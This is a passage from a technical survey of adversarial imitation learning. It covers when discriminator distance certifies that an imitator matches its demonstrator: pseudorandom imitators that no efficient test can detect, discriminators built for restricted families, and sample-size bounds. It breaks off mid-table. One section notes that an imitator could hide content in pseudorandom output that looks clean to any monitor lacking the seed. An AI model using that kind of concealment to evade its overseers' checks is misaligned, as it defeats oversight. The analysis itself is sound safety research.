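If some discriminator could tell the result from the target, steps 2 and 3 followed by that discriminator would form a larger network, still of polynomial size, that tells the pseudorandom bits from random ones. The proof puts a threshold on this network's output to get a yes-or-no test, which contradicts the assumption. The result is still far from the target in Wasserstein distance because a network given m bits can produce at most 2^m outputs, and a diverse target is far from any distribution on so few points. Switching to Gaussian seeds moves the output distribution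 by only a tiny Wasserstein distance.

In imitation, the d numbers could be the coordinates of one action or a whole run of behaviour. To use the construction over a whole run, a policy would have to carry the seed from step to step. An ordinary GAIL policy takes only the current state as input and draws fresh randomness at every step, so it could do this only if the state included the seed.

### How secure the generators are

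Confidence in Goldreich's generator comes mainly from failed attacks. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG* (2020) lists families of attack that researchers have analysed, including spectral and algebraic methods. It also proves that, for suitable rules, the generator is secure against memory-limited tests that read the output as a stream.

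*Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (Tan and Vasudevan, 2025) notes that two of the generator's output bits sometimes read exactly the same seed positions, which lets a discriminator tell the output from random. This happens with probability one over a polynomial, so the plain construction is only weakly secure, but cryptographers can convert a weak local generator into a strong one that reads more seed bits per output bit. Known algorithms break every five-bit rule once the output is longer than about m^1.5. The paper also proves for every rule that if recovering the seed is hard, then telling a shorter output from random is hard too.

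Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch*, broke a stronger form of the assumption. Some cryptographers had assumed that a rule called XOR-MAJ is secure whenever the seed positions are well spread out, meaning that any small group of output bits depends on almost as many different seed bits as possible. Hair and Sahai constructed well-spread positions for which a fast test distinguishes the output from random bits with constant advantage. An AI system, Codex running ChatGPT 6 Astra Ultra, found the key construction after they suggested a general strategy. The attack works on specially built positions and does not break Goldreich's candidate, which uses random ones.

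Proving security without any assumption is much harder, as Theorem 1.2 of Chen and colleagues shows. Such a proof for an explicit generator that stretches m uniform random numbers into about m·log m would imply breakthroughs in circuit complexity, such as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. This holds even if the proof only shows that a modest class of discriminators cannot tell the output from uniform numbers. The class need only contain ReLU networks of constant depth and polynomial Lipschitz constant, with a size slightly more than proportional to d. TC⁰ consists of the problems that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can solve with threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. NC¹ allows only ordinary logic gates, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

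The reason is that a few ReLU units can imitate a threshold gate, so a generator that fools these networks yields one that fools small threshold circuits. A circuit that could tell much better than chance whether the generator could have produced a given string would be a successful discriminator, so this problem must be hard for threshold circuits. The problem is also in NP, since anyone who has the seed can check a yes answer. Proving that a generator passes therefore proves that an explicit problem is hard for threshold circuits, and complexity theorists know very little about how to do that. For threshold circuits of any constant depth, the best general bound in 2022 dated from 1997 and showed only that computing the parity of n bits takes slightly more than n wires. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) still cites that bound and shows that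 networks of smooth sigmoid units can compute parity with a number of wires proportional to n, so even this bound does not carry over to them.

### An experiment with Goldreich's generator

Chen and colleagues also tried their idea on a small scale. They used Goldreich's generator with the five-bit rule to stretch 50 bits into 200, well below the m^1.5 limit of about 354. They trained four ReLU discriminators, with one, two, three and four hidden layers of 200 units each, to distinguish its output from random 200-bit strings. Training used the usual logarithmic loss and batches of 128 strings, and the generator stayed fixed throughout.

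They plotted the loss on test data minus 2 log 2, so that a discriminator that always outputs ½ scores zero and a useful one scores below zero. All four discriminators stayed above zero throughout training, so none learned to distinguish the generator's output from random strings, even though the generator can produce at most one in 2^150 of the possible strings.

This evidence is weaker than it may look. A loss above zero is worse than guessing, and each of these networks could have guessed by setting its last layer to zero. So training did not find the best discriminator in the class, and Chen and colleagues say they cannot guarantee finding it. The seed is also short enough for brute force. At a billion seeds a second, a program could try all 2^50 in about 13 days and identify the generator's strings almost without error.

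The theorem does not show that adversarial training produces generators like this. Chen and colleagues think it "quite unlikely" that natural training would, and suggest that the training process may steer networks away from them. But the construction is explicit, so someone who wanted such an imitator could build one. The construction depends on real randomness in the demonstrator's behaviour, which the imitator replaces with pseudorandomness. *Generative Models of Huge Objects* (2023) argues that when the target is a single unknown function, a model that fools distinguishers stronger than itself must be very close to that function.

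### Whether an undetectable difference matters

Chen and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a difference no efficient test can find does no harm. If no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a generator's output from the target, the output should be good enough for people and for any later use, since those uses presumably run in polynomial time as well. They suggest that closeness in total variation or Wasserstein distance may be too much to ask, and that a better measure would take computation into account.

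Many algorithms use random bits and give the right answer with a probability of at least 2/3. Suppose such an algorithm instead gets its bits from a pseudorandom generator, and no test of suitable size can tell these bits from random ones with an advantage of 1/6 or more. The University of Ottawa notes show that the algorithm is still right more than half the time, because running it and checking its answer is itself a test. This holds even if the total variation distance between the pseudorandom and the random bits is close to 1.

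The definition of a pseudorandom generator covers only tests that don't have the seed. Suppose a security guard picks patrol routes at random, and an imitator picks them with a pseudorandom generator. Observers can't tell the two apart unless they have the seed, which lets them predict every route the imitator picks. Cryptographers exploit this asymmetry. In an encryption scheme that Hair and Sahai propose, the sender encrypts a 0 as the output of a Goldreich generator and a 1 as a random string. Under their assumptions, only someone with a secret key can tell which is which. An imitator could hide content in its output in a similar way.

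A test that nobody can run today may also become practical later. Faster computers help a little, but a better algorithm can help much more, as the attack on XOR-MAJ did. This matters most when the behaviour leaves a permanent record, or when the imitator stays in use for years after its developers last tested it.

For most ordinary harms, the objection is right. If a fast program could recognise dangerous driving from a driver's recorded speeds and positions, that program would be an efficient test, and an imitator that passes all efficient tests must drive dangerously almost exactly as often as the demonstrator does. The same holds for harm that appears only later, provided that a fast program could simulate the behaviour's consequences, because simulating them and then checking the result is also an efficient test. This reasoning applies only if the imitator passes every test in the class,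 which a small loss from one trained discriminator does not establish. It also fails when the harm depends on someone who has the seed. A burglary timed to avoid the patrols is easy to recognise afterwards, but a simulation in which the burglar lacks the seed would not predict it.

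## Discriminators designed for one family of imitators

In the results on stored recordings and pseudorandom generators, the imitator can be almost anything. Someone who trains an imitator usually knows more about it, because its architecture limits the distributions it can produce. If the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to the same family of distributions, the discriminator only has to tell members of that family apart. For several families, a discriminator of moderate size does this well enough that a small d_F implies that the imitator's distribution is close to the demonstrator's.

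### Zero distance and small distance

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, start with the case d_F = 0, where every function in F has the same average on the demonstrator P and the imitator Q. Averaging is linear, so the same is true of every function in the span of F, meaning every weighted sum of functions in F plus a constant. If the span comes arbitrarily close to every bounded continuous function, then d_F = 0 only when P and Q are equal.

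F can meet this condition even if it contains only single neurons, each of which applies an activation function to a weighted sum of the inputs. A classical theorem shows that sums of such neurons can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, provided the activation is not a polynomial. A linear discriminator fails the condition, which is why it could not separate the car that always drives at 10 m/s from the one that alternates between 0 and 20. A single ReLU neuron can separate them, because max(0, v − 10) is always 0 for the first car and averages 5 for the second.

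Single neurons are enough for speeds because, as t increases, the average output of the neuron max(0, v − t) falls at a rate equal to the probability that v exceeds t. If two drivers give every such neuron the same average output, they therefore have the same probability of exceeding any given speed.

Training never reaches a distance of exactly zero, though, and a small distance means much less. Suppose we care about a function g that is not in F but equals w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ, with every fᵢ in F. The averages of each fᵢ differ by at most d_F, so

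|E_P[g] − E_Q[g]| ≤ (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) · d_F

Suppose we want g to measure how much more often the imitator exceeds 30 m/s. A ramp that rises from 0 at 30 m/s to 1 at 30.1 m/s approximates this, and it equals 10·max(0, v − 30) − 10·max(0, v − 30.1). The absolute values of the weights add up to 20, so a d_F of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.2. A sharper ramp needs larger weights, so the same d_F would allow a larger gap.

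The problem gets much worse with more dimensions. Zhang and colleagues bound the bounded-Lipschitz distance, which is the discriminator distance for 1-Lipschitz functions with values from −1 to 1. When F consists of single ReLU neurons on inputs of length at most 1, the bound is d_F to the power 2/(d+3), up to constants and logarithms. Without those factors, a bound of 0.1 requires a d_F of 0.01 in one dimension and about 0.0000003 in ten. Measuring a gap that small takes about 10¹³ recordings. A larger network may have the same span as a single neuron, but it can represent g with smaller weights, so the same d_F gives a tighter bound.

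### The log-density ratio

One particular choice of g gives a bound on KL divergence. Let g be the log-density ratio, log(P/Q). By definition, KL(P‖Q) is the average of g over P, and KL(Q‖P) is minus the average of g over Q. Adding them gives

KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) = E_P[g] − E_Q[g]

The right-hand side is the gap that g would show as a discriminator. If g lies in the span of F with weights that add up to Λ, the earlier inequality gives

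KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) ≤ Λ · d_F

The smaller of the two KL terms is at most half their sum, so Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ ½·√(Λ·d_F). If the span contains only an approximation to g, accurate to within ε everywhere, the bound on that sum grows by 2ε.

GAIL's best discriminator, D = Q/(P + Q), contains the same function, because log((1 − D)/D) = log(P/Q). The condition is therefore close to requiring that the network can compute the best discriminator's output before the last step squeezes it between 0 and 1.

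An imitator that replays stored points does not meet the condition. It has no log-density ratio with a continuous demonstrator, and the KL divergence is infinite no matter how small d_F is.

The condition is easier to meet for whole runs of behaviour than for single state-action pairs. The probability of a run is a product of the probabilities of the starting state, of each action and of each change of state. If both policies act in the same environment, everything except the action probabilities cancels:

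log( P(run) / Q(run) ) = Σₜ [ log π_P(aₜ|sₜ) − log π_Q(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Here π_P and π_Q are the demonstrator's and the imitator's policies, both of which choose actions based only on the current state. A discriminator that receives whole runs and can compute the action probabilities of any policy in the family meets the condition, even if nobody can model the environment. GAIL's discriminator receives only single state-action pairs, for which the environment terms do not cancel because how often a policy visits a state depends on the environment.

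With finite data, Zhang and colleagues bound KL(P‖Q) by Λ times the sum of three errors, which come from the limited number of recordings, the gap between the demonstrator and the best imitator in the family, and imperfect training. A richer family of imitators narrows that gap but can increase Λ, because the discriminators then have to express more log-density ratios.

Bounds of this kind have uses outside imitation. In *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022) assume that the span of F contains the log-density ratio of every pair of generators. With some further assumptions, they prove that nobody can reliably tell from a GAN's output whether a given record was among its m training samples. For any method of guessing, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by at most a multiple of m^(−1/4). The chain above gives the same exponent,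 since the sampling error in d_F shrinks as m^(−1/2) and Pinsker's inequality takes a square root. Lin, Sekar and Fanti also assume that the approximation and optimisation errors are negligible, and their bounds are informative only if this is true.

Zhang and colleagues compared the loss with the likelihood of held-out data on two small problems. A higher likelihood means a lower KL(P‖Q). In the first, the demonstrator was a two-dimensional Gaussian, so the log-density ratio between it and any imitator was quadratic. The loss came close to zero both with quadratic discriminators and with a network of 500 hidden neurons, but the quadratic discriminators produced the imitator with the higher likelihood.

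In the second problem, the demonstrator was a mixture of eight very narrow Gaussians around a circle. The imitator's samples looked almost the same as real ones, yet late in training the log-likelihood swung wildly and was minus infinity more than half the time. With distributions this narrow, the log-density ratio is too extreme for the discriminator network to approximate. Likelihood was a poor guide here too, because training on it alone gave a better score, about 2.7 against 2.0, but failed to recover all eight components.

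### Families with a matching discriminator

Bai and colleagues use the term restricted approximability for a discriminator class that works almost as well as all 1-Lipschitz functions, as long as P and Q both belong to a given family. In the typical case this means that for every P and Q in the family,

c₁ · W(P,Q)^α ≤ d_F(P,Q) ≤ c₂ · W(P,Q)

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, α lies between 1 and 2, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive numbers. The left-hand inequality guarantees that W is small whenever d_F is small, so a small d_F is not false reassurance. The right-hand inequality guarantees that a good imitator gets a small d_F. If F also has a low Rademacher complexity, a moderate sample is enough to measure d_F, so within the family there is no need to choose between overfitting and missing modes.

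For Gaussian distributions, F can again be the single ReLU neurons. Theorem 3.1 gives

c · (1/√d) · (σ_min/σ_max) · W(P,Q) ≤ d_F(P,Q) ≤ W(P,Q)

where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest standard deviations that the family allows in any direction. The proof gives c ≈ 0.2. It shows that one neuron can detect at least half of any difference in means, and that a neuron with its threshold midway between the two means detects a difference in spread.

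The factor 1/√d appears because each neuron responds to its input along only one direction. If the target is a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions and the imitator is 10% wider in every direction, the Wasserstein distance between them is about 1.0, but the best single neuron shows a gap of only 0.04. The Wasserstein distance combines the differences in all 100 directions, so it can be large even when the difference in each direction is small.

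Exponential families are a broader class. Their densities have the form exp(θ·T(x))/Z(θ), where T(x) is a fixed list of features, θ is a list of weights that picks out one member of the family, and Z(θ) makes the total probability 1. The log-density ratio of two members is linear in T(x), so linear discriminators on these features are enough. If the variance of the features lies between γ and β in every direction, for every member of the family, then

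γ · √(2·KL/β) ≤ d_F ≤ β · √(2·KL/γ)

This is Theorem 3.2 of Bai and colleagues, with a factor of √2 that the proof requires but the published upper bound omits. For Gaussians with variance 1 and unknown mean, γ and β are both 1 and the two bounds coincide, so d_F with a discriminator linear in speed determines the KL divergence exactly.

A mixture of Gaussians with equal, fixed spread is a simple model of a demonstrator with several kinds of behaviour. If the spread is 1 and every centre lies within a distance R of the origin, Bai and colleagues design a network with one hidden layer for which d_F is at least W²/(R² + 1). Suppose 90% of the demonstrator's behaviour centres on 0 and the rest on 10, and the imitator never produces the second kind. Then W is 1, so with R = 10 the theorem guarantees a gap of about 0.01. The true gap is at least 4.8, the sum of the two KL divergences. The bound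 is very loose here, but it still guarantees that the discriminator detects the missing mode.

### Networks that can be run backwards

Neural generators are harder because their densities usually have no simple formula. Bai and colleagues therefore consider invertible networks, which map d random Gaussian numbers to d outputs in such a way that every output comes from exactly one input. Running the network backwards recovers this input, and a standard formula then gives the density:

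log p(x) = log φ(z) + log |det J|

Here z is the recovered input, φ is its Gaussian density, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the inverse. The determinant measures how much the network squeezes or stretches space around x. Its logarithm is easier to compute than it looks, because the part that depends only on the weights is the same for every x, and the discriminator can represent that part with a single constant. The rest is a sum over the hidden layers. For a generator with ℓ layers, a discriminator with at most ℓ + 2 layers can compute the log-density ratio of any two members of the family.

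With these discriminators, d_F is at least the sum of the two KL divergences. A further result, a transport inequality, shows that W² is at most a constant times this sum whenever the generator does not stretch its Gaussian inputs too much. Together they give Theorem 4.2:

W² ≤ C · d_F

W also gives an upper bound on d_F, apart from a tiny extra term. Such generators can have exponentially many modes in d, and if d_F is small enough, most of those modes appear in the imitator. The number of recordings needed grows polynomially with the dimension, provided the other limits on the network stay fixed.

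The constant C can be large. In the proof, it is the square of the largest factor by which the generator can stretch distances. If each of ten layers can double distances, C is about a million, and a d_F of 0.01 then guarantees only that W is at most 100.

Invertible networks spread their output over the whole space, but real data often lie on a thin surface within it. A deterministic policy is an example, because the state fixes the action. KL divergence is then infinite unless the two surfaces coincide. For generators with fewer inputs than outputs, Bai and colleagues add Gaussian noise of size β to both distributions, which gives them densities, and choose β to minimise

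√( d_F(noisy P, noisy Q) + β·log(1/β) )

They require the generator to be injective, meaning that no two inputs give the same output. Theorem 4.5 then shows that W is at most a constant times this minimum. The bound in the other direction is weak, limiting the minimum only to a multiple of W to the power 1/6, plus a very small term. When W is one millionth, its sixth root is 0.1, so a nearly perfect imitator could still get a substantial score. For safety, making a good imitator look bad is a better error than making a bad one look good.

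### Sets where one candidate is more likely than another

A classical construction from statistics, named after Henry Scheffé and Yannis Yatracos, controls total variation directly. It uses one discriminator for each ordered pair of candidate distributions in the imitator's family, which outputs 1 wherever the first candidate has the higher density and 0 elsewhere. The set where it outputs 1 is the event on which the two candidates differ most in probability, so d_F equals total variation for any two candidates.

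The construction also copes with a demonstrator outside the family. Let Q be the imitator and Q* the candidate closest to the demonstrator P. By the triangle inequality,

TV(P,Q) ≤ TV(P,Q*) + TV(Q*,Q)

The last term equals d_F(Q*,Q), which is at most d_F(Q*,P) + d_F(P,Q). Since d_F(Q*,P) is at most TV(P,Q*), this gives

TV(P,Q) ≤ 2·TV(P,Q*) + d_F(P,Q)

If some candidate is within 0.02 of the demonstrator and d_F is 0.05, the imitator is within 0.09.

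With 1,000 candidates there are about a million of these sets. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, about 3,500 independent recordings are enough to estimate the demonstrator's probability of each set to within 0.05, with 95% confidence for all the sets at once, in any number of dimensions. But this requires knowing the density of every candidate and comparing the candidates in pairs, which nobody can do one by one for all the policies a neural network can represent. For invertible networks, the sign of the discriminator that Bai and colleagues designed gives the same sets, but a yes-or-no output has no useful gradient for training the imitator.

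### Two drivers with Gaussian speeds

Suppose a demonstrator's speed is Gaussian with mean 10 m/s and standard deviation 1 m/s, and an imitator's has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s. Suppose we also know that both speeds are Gaussian, with standard deviations in this range. Each class of discriminators then supports a different conclusion:

| Discriminator | Gap it shows | What the gap guarantees | True distance |
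|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear function of speed | 0 | Nothing, since the spreads may differ | W = 0.40, TV = 0.19 |
| Best single neuron, max(0, v − 10) | 0.20 | W ≤ 1.5 | W = 0.40 |
| Log-density ratio, 0.41 − 0.28·(v − 10)² | 0.35 | TV ≤ 0.29 | TV = 0.19 |
| Scheffé set, "between 8.79 and 11.21 m/s" | 0.19 | TV = 0.19 | TV = 0.19 |

The demonstrator's speed lies in the Scheffé set 77% of the time and the imitator's 58%, which gives the gap of 0.19. The guarantee for the single neuron is 0.20 × 1.5 × 5, where 1.5 is the ratio of the standard deviations and 5 is the inverse of the constant in Theorem 3.1.

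All these guarantees depend on both speeds being Gaussian. An imitator that drives at 9 m/s half the time and at 11 m/s the other half has the same mean and variance as the demonstrator. Every quadratic discriminator, including every log-density ratio between two Gaussians, then has a gap of exactly zero, even though TV is 1.

The guarantees also require the largest gap achievable by any discriminator in the class, which may exceed the gap measured with one discriminator during training. If a badly trained quadratic discriminator gave a gap of 0.01 between the two Gaussian drivers, using that gap in the bound would give TV ≤ 0.05, when the true value is 0.19.

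### How well the designed discriminators work

Bai and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data, measuring d_F with a new discriminator trained against the frozen imitator.

In one experiment, generators with two hidden layers of 50 units learned to produce points on a circle or a spiral in the plane. The theorems do not cover these curves, and the discriminators were ordinary ReLU networks. Even so, d_F and the Wasserstein distance fell together, and after 10,000 steps the samples were very close to the true curves.

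In another experiment, the demonstrator was a random invertible network with two layers and ten outputs, and the discriminators had the designed architecture. The KL divergence started between about 10 and 30, and the best of the runs brought it below 1. The freshly measured d_F followed the KL divergence much better than the training loss did, both within each run and across runs. This is good evidence that d_F is informative in such a family. It doesn't show that the imitation was close, because a KL divergence of 1 guarantees only that TV is at most 0.71.

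They also compared pairs of generators that differed by a small random change to the weights. The correlation between the logarithms of d_F and of the summed KL divergences was 0.73 with the designed discriminators and 0.75 with ordinary ones. The special architecture may therefore matter less than the theory implies, perhaps because a large enough ordinary network can also approximate the log-density ratio. But random changes to the weights are a mild test, because they are unlikely to produce an imitator, such as a pseudorandom generator, whose output differs from the target in ways the discriminator can't detect.

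### Why pseudorandom imitators are excluded

These results don't conflict with the theorem of Chen and colleagues, because the pseudorandom imitator in that theorem lies outside every family described here. Bai and colleagues cite pseudorandom functions as their reason for restricting the generators.

For neural generators, the key restriction is that the network can be run backwards. The proof for injective networks uses a discriminator that recovers an approximate seed from the output, one layer at a time. This works because a small network can compute each layer's inverse without magnifying errors too much. A pseudorandom generator cannot be efficiently invertible. If a fast program could recover its seed, it could also tell the generator's strings from random ones by running the generator on the recovered seed and comparing the outputs.

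Chen and colleagues' network has no such inverse, because its steep ramps keep little more than the sign of each seed number.

The imitator has to belong to the restricted family too, because a well-behaved demonstrator is not enough. A uniform distribution on a cube is about as simple as a demonstrator can be, and the discriminator still cannot distinguish the pseudorandom imitator from it. The theorems for neural generators do not directly apply to standard policy networks, because these often use ReLU layers of varying width, which are not invertible in general.

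## Guarantees for costs the discriminator class contains

Theorems about special families require the demonstrator and the imitator to belong to a family chosen in advance. A guarantee limited to certain costs doesn't need that condition. A cost is a function c(s,a) that gives each state-action pair a number, such as the fuel used in that step, or 1 if the car is over the speed limit and 0 if not. If the cost lies in the span of F, a small d_F implies that the imitator incurs about as much of it as the demonstrator does.

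This applies even to the imitator that replays 100 million stored points. Its TV from a continuous demonstrator is 1, so some cost separates the two completely, but that cost assigns 1 to every pair missing from the store, and few people would care about it. On any cost that a discriminator of the given size can compute, the imitator and demonstrator differ by at most 0.1 per step.

### From discriminator distance to total cost

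Suppose the cost is exactly a weighted sum of discriminators plus a constant, with absolute weights that add up to C. The inequality behind the KL bounds then applies, with the cost in place of the log-density ratio:

|E_Q[c] − E_P[c]| ≤ C · d_F

More often the cost is only close to such a sum. Call the sum h, and suppose that c and h never differ by more than δ. Replacing c with h changes the imitator's average by at most δ. Moving from the imitator's average of h to the demonstrator's changes it by at most C·d_F, and replacing h with c again adds at most another δ. Together,

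|E_Q[c] − E_P[c]| ≤ C · d_F + 2δ

h has to approximate c wherever the imitator goes, including states that the demonstrator never visits. Checking that h and c agree on the recordings covers only the demonstrator's half of the 2δ.

Both bounds concern the average cost per step. P and Q are occupancy measures multiplied by 1 − γ, so the expected total discounted cost of a run, J, is the per-step average divided by 1 − γ, as Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, write it. The bound becomes

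|J(imitator) − J(demonstrator)| ≤ (C · d_F + 2δ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the gap by 100. For the ramp that approximates "faster than 30 m/s", where C is 20, a d_F of 0.01 allows a total gap of 20, when the highest possible total is 100. If the cost is in F, C is 1 and the same d_F allows a total gap of only 1.

Because d_F uses the absolute value of the gap, it also counts an imitator that crashes less often than its demonstrator as a mismatch. Some papers use a one-sided distance instead. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) uses the largest amount by which the demonstrator outscores the imitator on any reward in the class. If this is zero or less, the imitator does at least as well as the demonstrator on every reward in the class, and may do better. But if the class contains the negative of each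 of its rewards, the one-sided distance equals the two-sided one, so doing better again counts as a mismatch.

### What finite data and imperfect training add

In practice nobody knows d_F exactly. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, give a bound in terms of the data and the training. Their Theorem 2 concerns a reward r, which is a cost with the sign reversed, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. If r lies in the span of F, then with high probability

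J_r(demonstrator) − J_r(imitator) ≤ ‖r‖_F / (1 − γ) · (approximation + estimation + optimisation)

where J_r is the expected total discounted reward. The terms are as follows:

- The compatible coefficient ‖r‖_F is the smallest C with which a weighted sum of discriminators can produce r. Xu and colleagues describe it as the number of functions needed, but their definition adds up absolute weights, so a single function with a weight of 20 counts as 20.
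- The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of a run.
- The approximation error is the smallest measured distance that any policy in the imitator's class could reach. It stays large if the policy network is too small to copy the demonstrator.
- The estimation error comes from having only m state-action pairs from each side. It is twice the Rademacher complexity of F on the demonstrator's pairs, plus the same for the imitator's, plus 12Δ·√(log(2/η)/m). Δ is the largest absolute value that a discriminator can output, and η is the probability that the bound fails.
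- The optimisation error is the amount by which the trained imitator's measured distance exceeds the smallest one possible.

With Δ = 1 and 95% confidence, the last part of the estimation error is 0.23 for 10,000 pairs and 0.023 for a million. For the ramp, with C = 20 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the total gap with a million pairs would be at least 46 out of 100, even if every other error were zero. The theorem is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for certifying a particular imitator.

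Xu and colleagues warn against reading too much into a small distance when F is simple. If F contains only constant functions, d_F is zero for every pair of policies, however much their rewards differ. Theorem 2 still holds, but the span of F then contains only constants, so the theorem applies only to rewards that give every policy the same value. A richer class brings more rewards into the span and can lower ‖r‖_F, but it also raises the Rademacher complexity.

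They tested for this trade-off in simulated locomotion by penalizing discriminators whose output changes quickly, which in effect shrinks F. A moderate penalty gave better imitators than no penalty or a heavy one. According to the theory, using fewer layers in the discriminator should also have helped, but they saw no significant effect.

Bai and colleagues describe this dilemma for GANs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had already described it for imitation learning as a trade-off between generalisation and representation. They recommend finding the best compromise but give no rule for doing so.

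Chen and colleagues also account for the dependence between consecutive steps of a run, which the sample bound for the neural net distance does not cover. They assume that the influence of the past on the demonstrator's behaviour fades exponentially. The proof cuts each run into blocks and treats the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks separately, so that the blocks in each group are far enough apart to be almost independent. With this method, n runs of T steps count as about nT/ζ independent samples, where ζ is larger when this influence fades more slowly. If ζ is 100, a million recorded steps count as about 10,000 independent samples. For a discriminator with D layers of width d, the error is about √(d²D·ζ/(nT)), up to logarithmic factors. Since d²D is roughly the number of parameters, this agrees with the sample bound for independent data.

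Neither theorem shows that training gets close to the smallest possible distance. Chen and colleagues prove only that a gradient method reaches a stationary point, where small changes to either network no longer help. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues proves a stronger result for two-layer ReLU networks, that with alternating updates the one-sided distance falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of iterations.

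### How errors grow over a run

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, compare adversarial imitation with other methods by asking which averages, or moments, each one matches. A reward moment is the average of a function that scores one step at a time. An action-value moment is the average of a function that scores an action by its total effect on the rest of the run. For runs of T steps and an average matching error of ε per step, the worst cases are:

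| Moments matched | States used in the comparison | Needed for training | Gap in total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (GAIL) | The imitator's own | Recordings and an environment | Order of εT |
| Action-value (cloning) | The demonstrator's recorded ones | Recordings only | Order of εT² |
| Action-value, with questions (DAgger) | The imitator's own | An environment and a demonstrator who answers questions | Order of εHT |

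In the DAgger method, the demonstrator supplies the action it would take in states the imitator has reached. H is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from a mistake. Swamy and colleagues prove that the first two rates cannot be improved in general.

They use the example of a cliff. Suppose a run has 100 steps and starts at the edge. The demonstrator never steps off. The imitator steps off immediately in 10% of runs and, because it cannot climb back, incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Its expected total cost is 10. On the demonstrator's recorded states, the two disagree only at the first step, and only 10% of the time, so the average disagreement over the 100 steps is 0.001. On the imitator's own runs, 10% of steps carry the cost, so a discriminator that can compute the cost measures a gap of 0.1. An error of 0.001 on recorded states is therefore compatible with a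 total cost of 0.001 × 100² = 10. If the gap on the imitator's own runs were 0.001, its total cost would be at most 0.1.

The better rate is harder to achieve, for two reasons. First, if the demonstrator cannot recover from mistakes either, Swamy and colleagues show that an action error of κ in a single state can produce a performance gap on the order of κT². To keep its reward-moment error fixed, an imitator may therefore have to make mistakes less and less often as runs get longer. Second, matching reward moments means searching among whole runs. If each of 10 actions leads to a different state, 20 steps give 10²⁰ possible runs. Matching action values on recorded states requires only a choice among 10 actions at each of the 20 steps.

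Xu and colleagues prove similar rates for discounted runs, with 1/(1 − γ) for GAIL and 1/(1 − γ)² for cloning. In their locomotion experiments with only three demonstrations per task, cloning fell behind GAIL as the effective length of a run grew. They do not claim that GAIL is better overall, and they found cloning competitive when it had plenty of demonstrations. Later theoretical results are more favorable to cloning. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* that Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that the error of cloning can fall as 1/N with N demonstrations if the demonstrator is deterministic, without any practice in the environment.

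### How many demonstrations the recent theorems require

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study a method that learns a model of the environment and, in parallel, searches a class R for rewards on which the demonstrator outscores the imitator. To bring the gap in total reward below ε for every reward in R, the number of demonstrations it needs is, up to constants and logarithms,

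N ≈ σ²·log|R| / ε² + log|R| / ε

Here |R| is the number of rewards in the class, or a count of distinguishable ones if the class is infinite. σ² is the variance of the demonstrator's total reward across runs, under the reward in R that makes it largest. A bound that depends on this variance is called second-order. With a million rewards and ε = 0.01, the first term is about 35,000 when the variance is 0.25, the largest possible for totals between 0 and 1. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the first term drops to about 1,400, and the second term adds another 1,400.

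The theorem assumes that R contains the true reward and that the total reward of any run lies between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the method's other two classes contain the true environment and the optimal policy. In the notation above, δ is zero by assumption.

Adversarial imitation needs far fewer demonstrations when R is narrow. If R contains a single reward, it needs none, because the problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning. The number of demonstrations needed for cloning depends instead on the number of candidate policies, so Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial imitation has the advantage when R is highly structured. Cloning has the advantage when the demonstrator is simple and deterministic but the environment is random.

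They also tested a practical version on three simulated robots, with 64 demonstrations each. On the humanoid it scored 5,816, against 5,885 for the demonstrator, 1,614 for GAIL and 343 for cloning. On the other two robots it did about as well as the best earlier method. The scores come from the benchmark's own reward, so they don't measure how well the imitator matched the demonstrator on other costs.

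Zhou and colleagues get a faster rate by adding two penalties, one on the imitator's departure from a fixed reference policy and one on the squared rewards. With N demonstrations and K practice runs, the gap in this penalised objective falls as 1/N + 1/K, even if the demonstrator acts at random. Halving the error takes about twice as much data, rather than the four times that a 1/ε² rate requires.

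The reward class must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and its values must lie between −1 and 1. It must also have a finite covering number, so that finitely many functions come close to all the rest. The theorem also requires Bellman completeness, which means that for every reward in the class, the functions that the method uses to predict future reward can represent the sum of the immediate reward (adjusted for the penalty) and the expected future value. The theorem doesn't assume that the class contains the true reward, but its guarantee covers only rewards in the class.

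Zhou and colleagues say that their rate does not carry over to the ordinary gap between demonstrator and imitator. By the definition of their objective, even if the penalised gap is zero, the imitator can be worse than the demonstrator on a reward r by as much as the penalty on r, before counting the penalty on the policy. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a reward of size 1 at each of 100 steps, the penalty on r is 5, and more data does not reduce it. They also list a 2026 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour with an error of order 1/N for rewards that are linear in a list of features, but that error is a KL divergence between whole runs.

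### A pedestrian outside the class

None of these guarantees covers costs that the class can't approximate. Suppose F contains two functions, the car's speed and its offset from the centre of the lane, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The cost that matters is 1 when the car is within 2 m of a pedestrian and 0 otherwise. Pedestrians are present in 1% of steps, always on the right and 1.8 m from the side of a centred car.

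| Driver | Beside a pedestrian | On an empty road | Steps within 2 m of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
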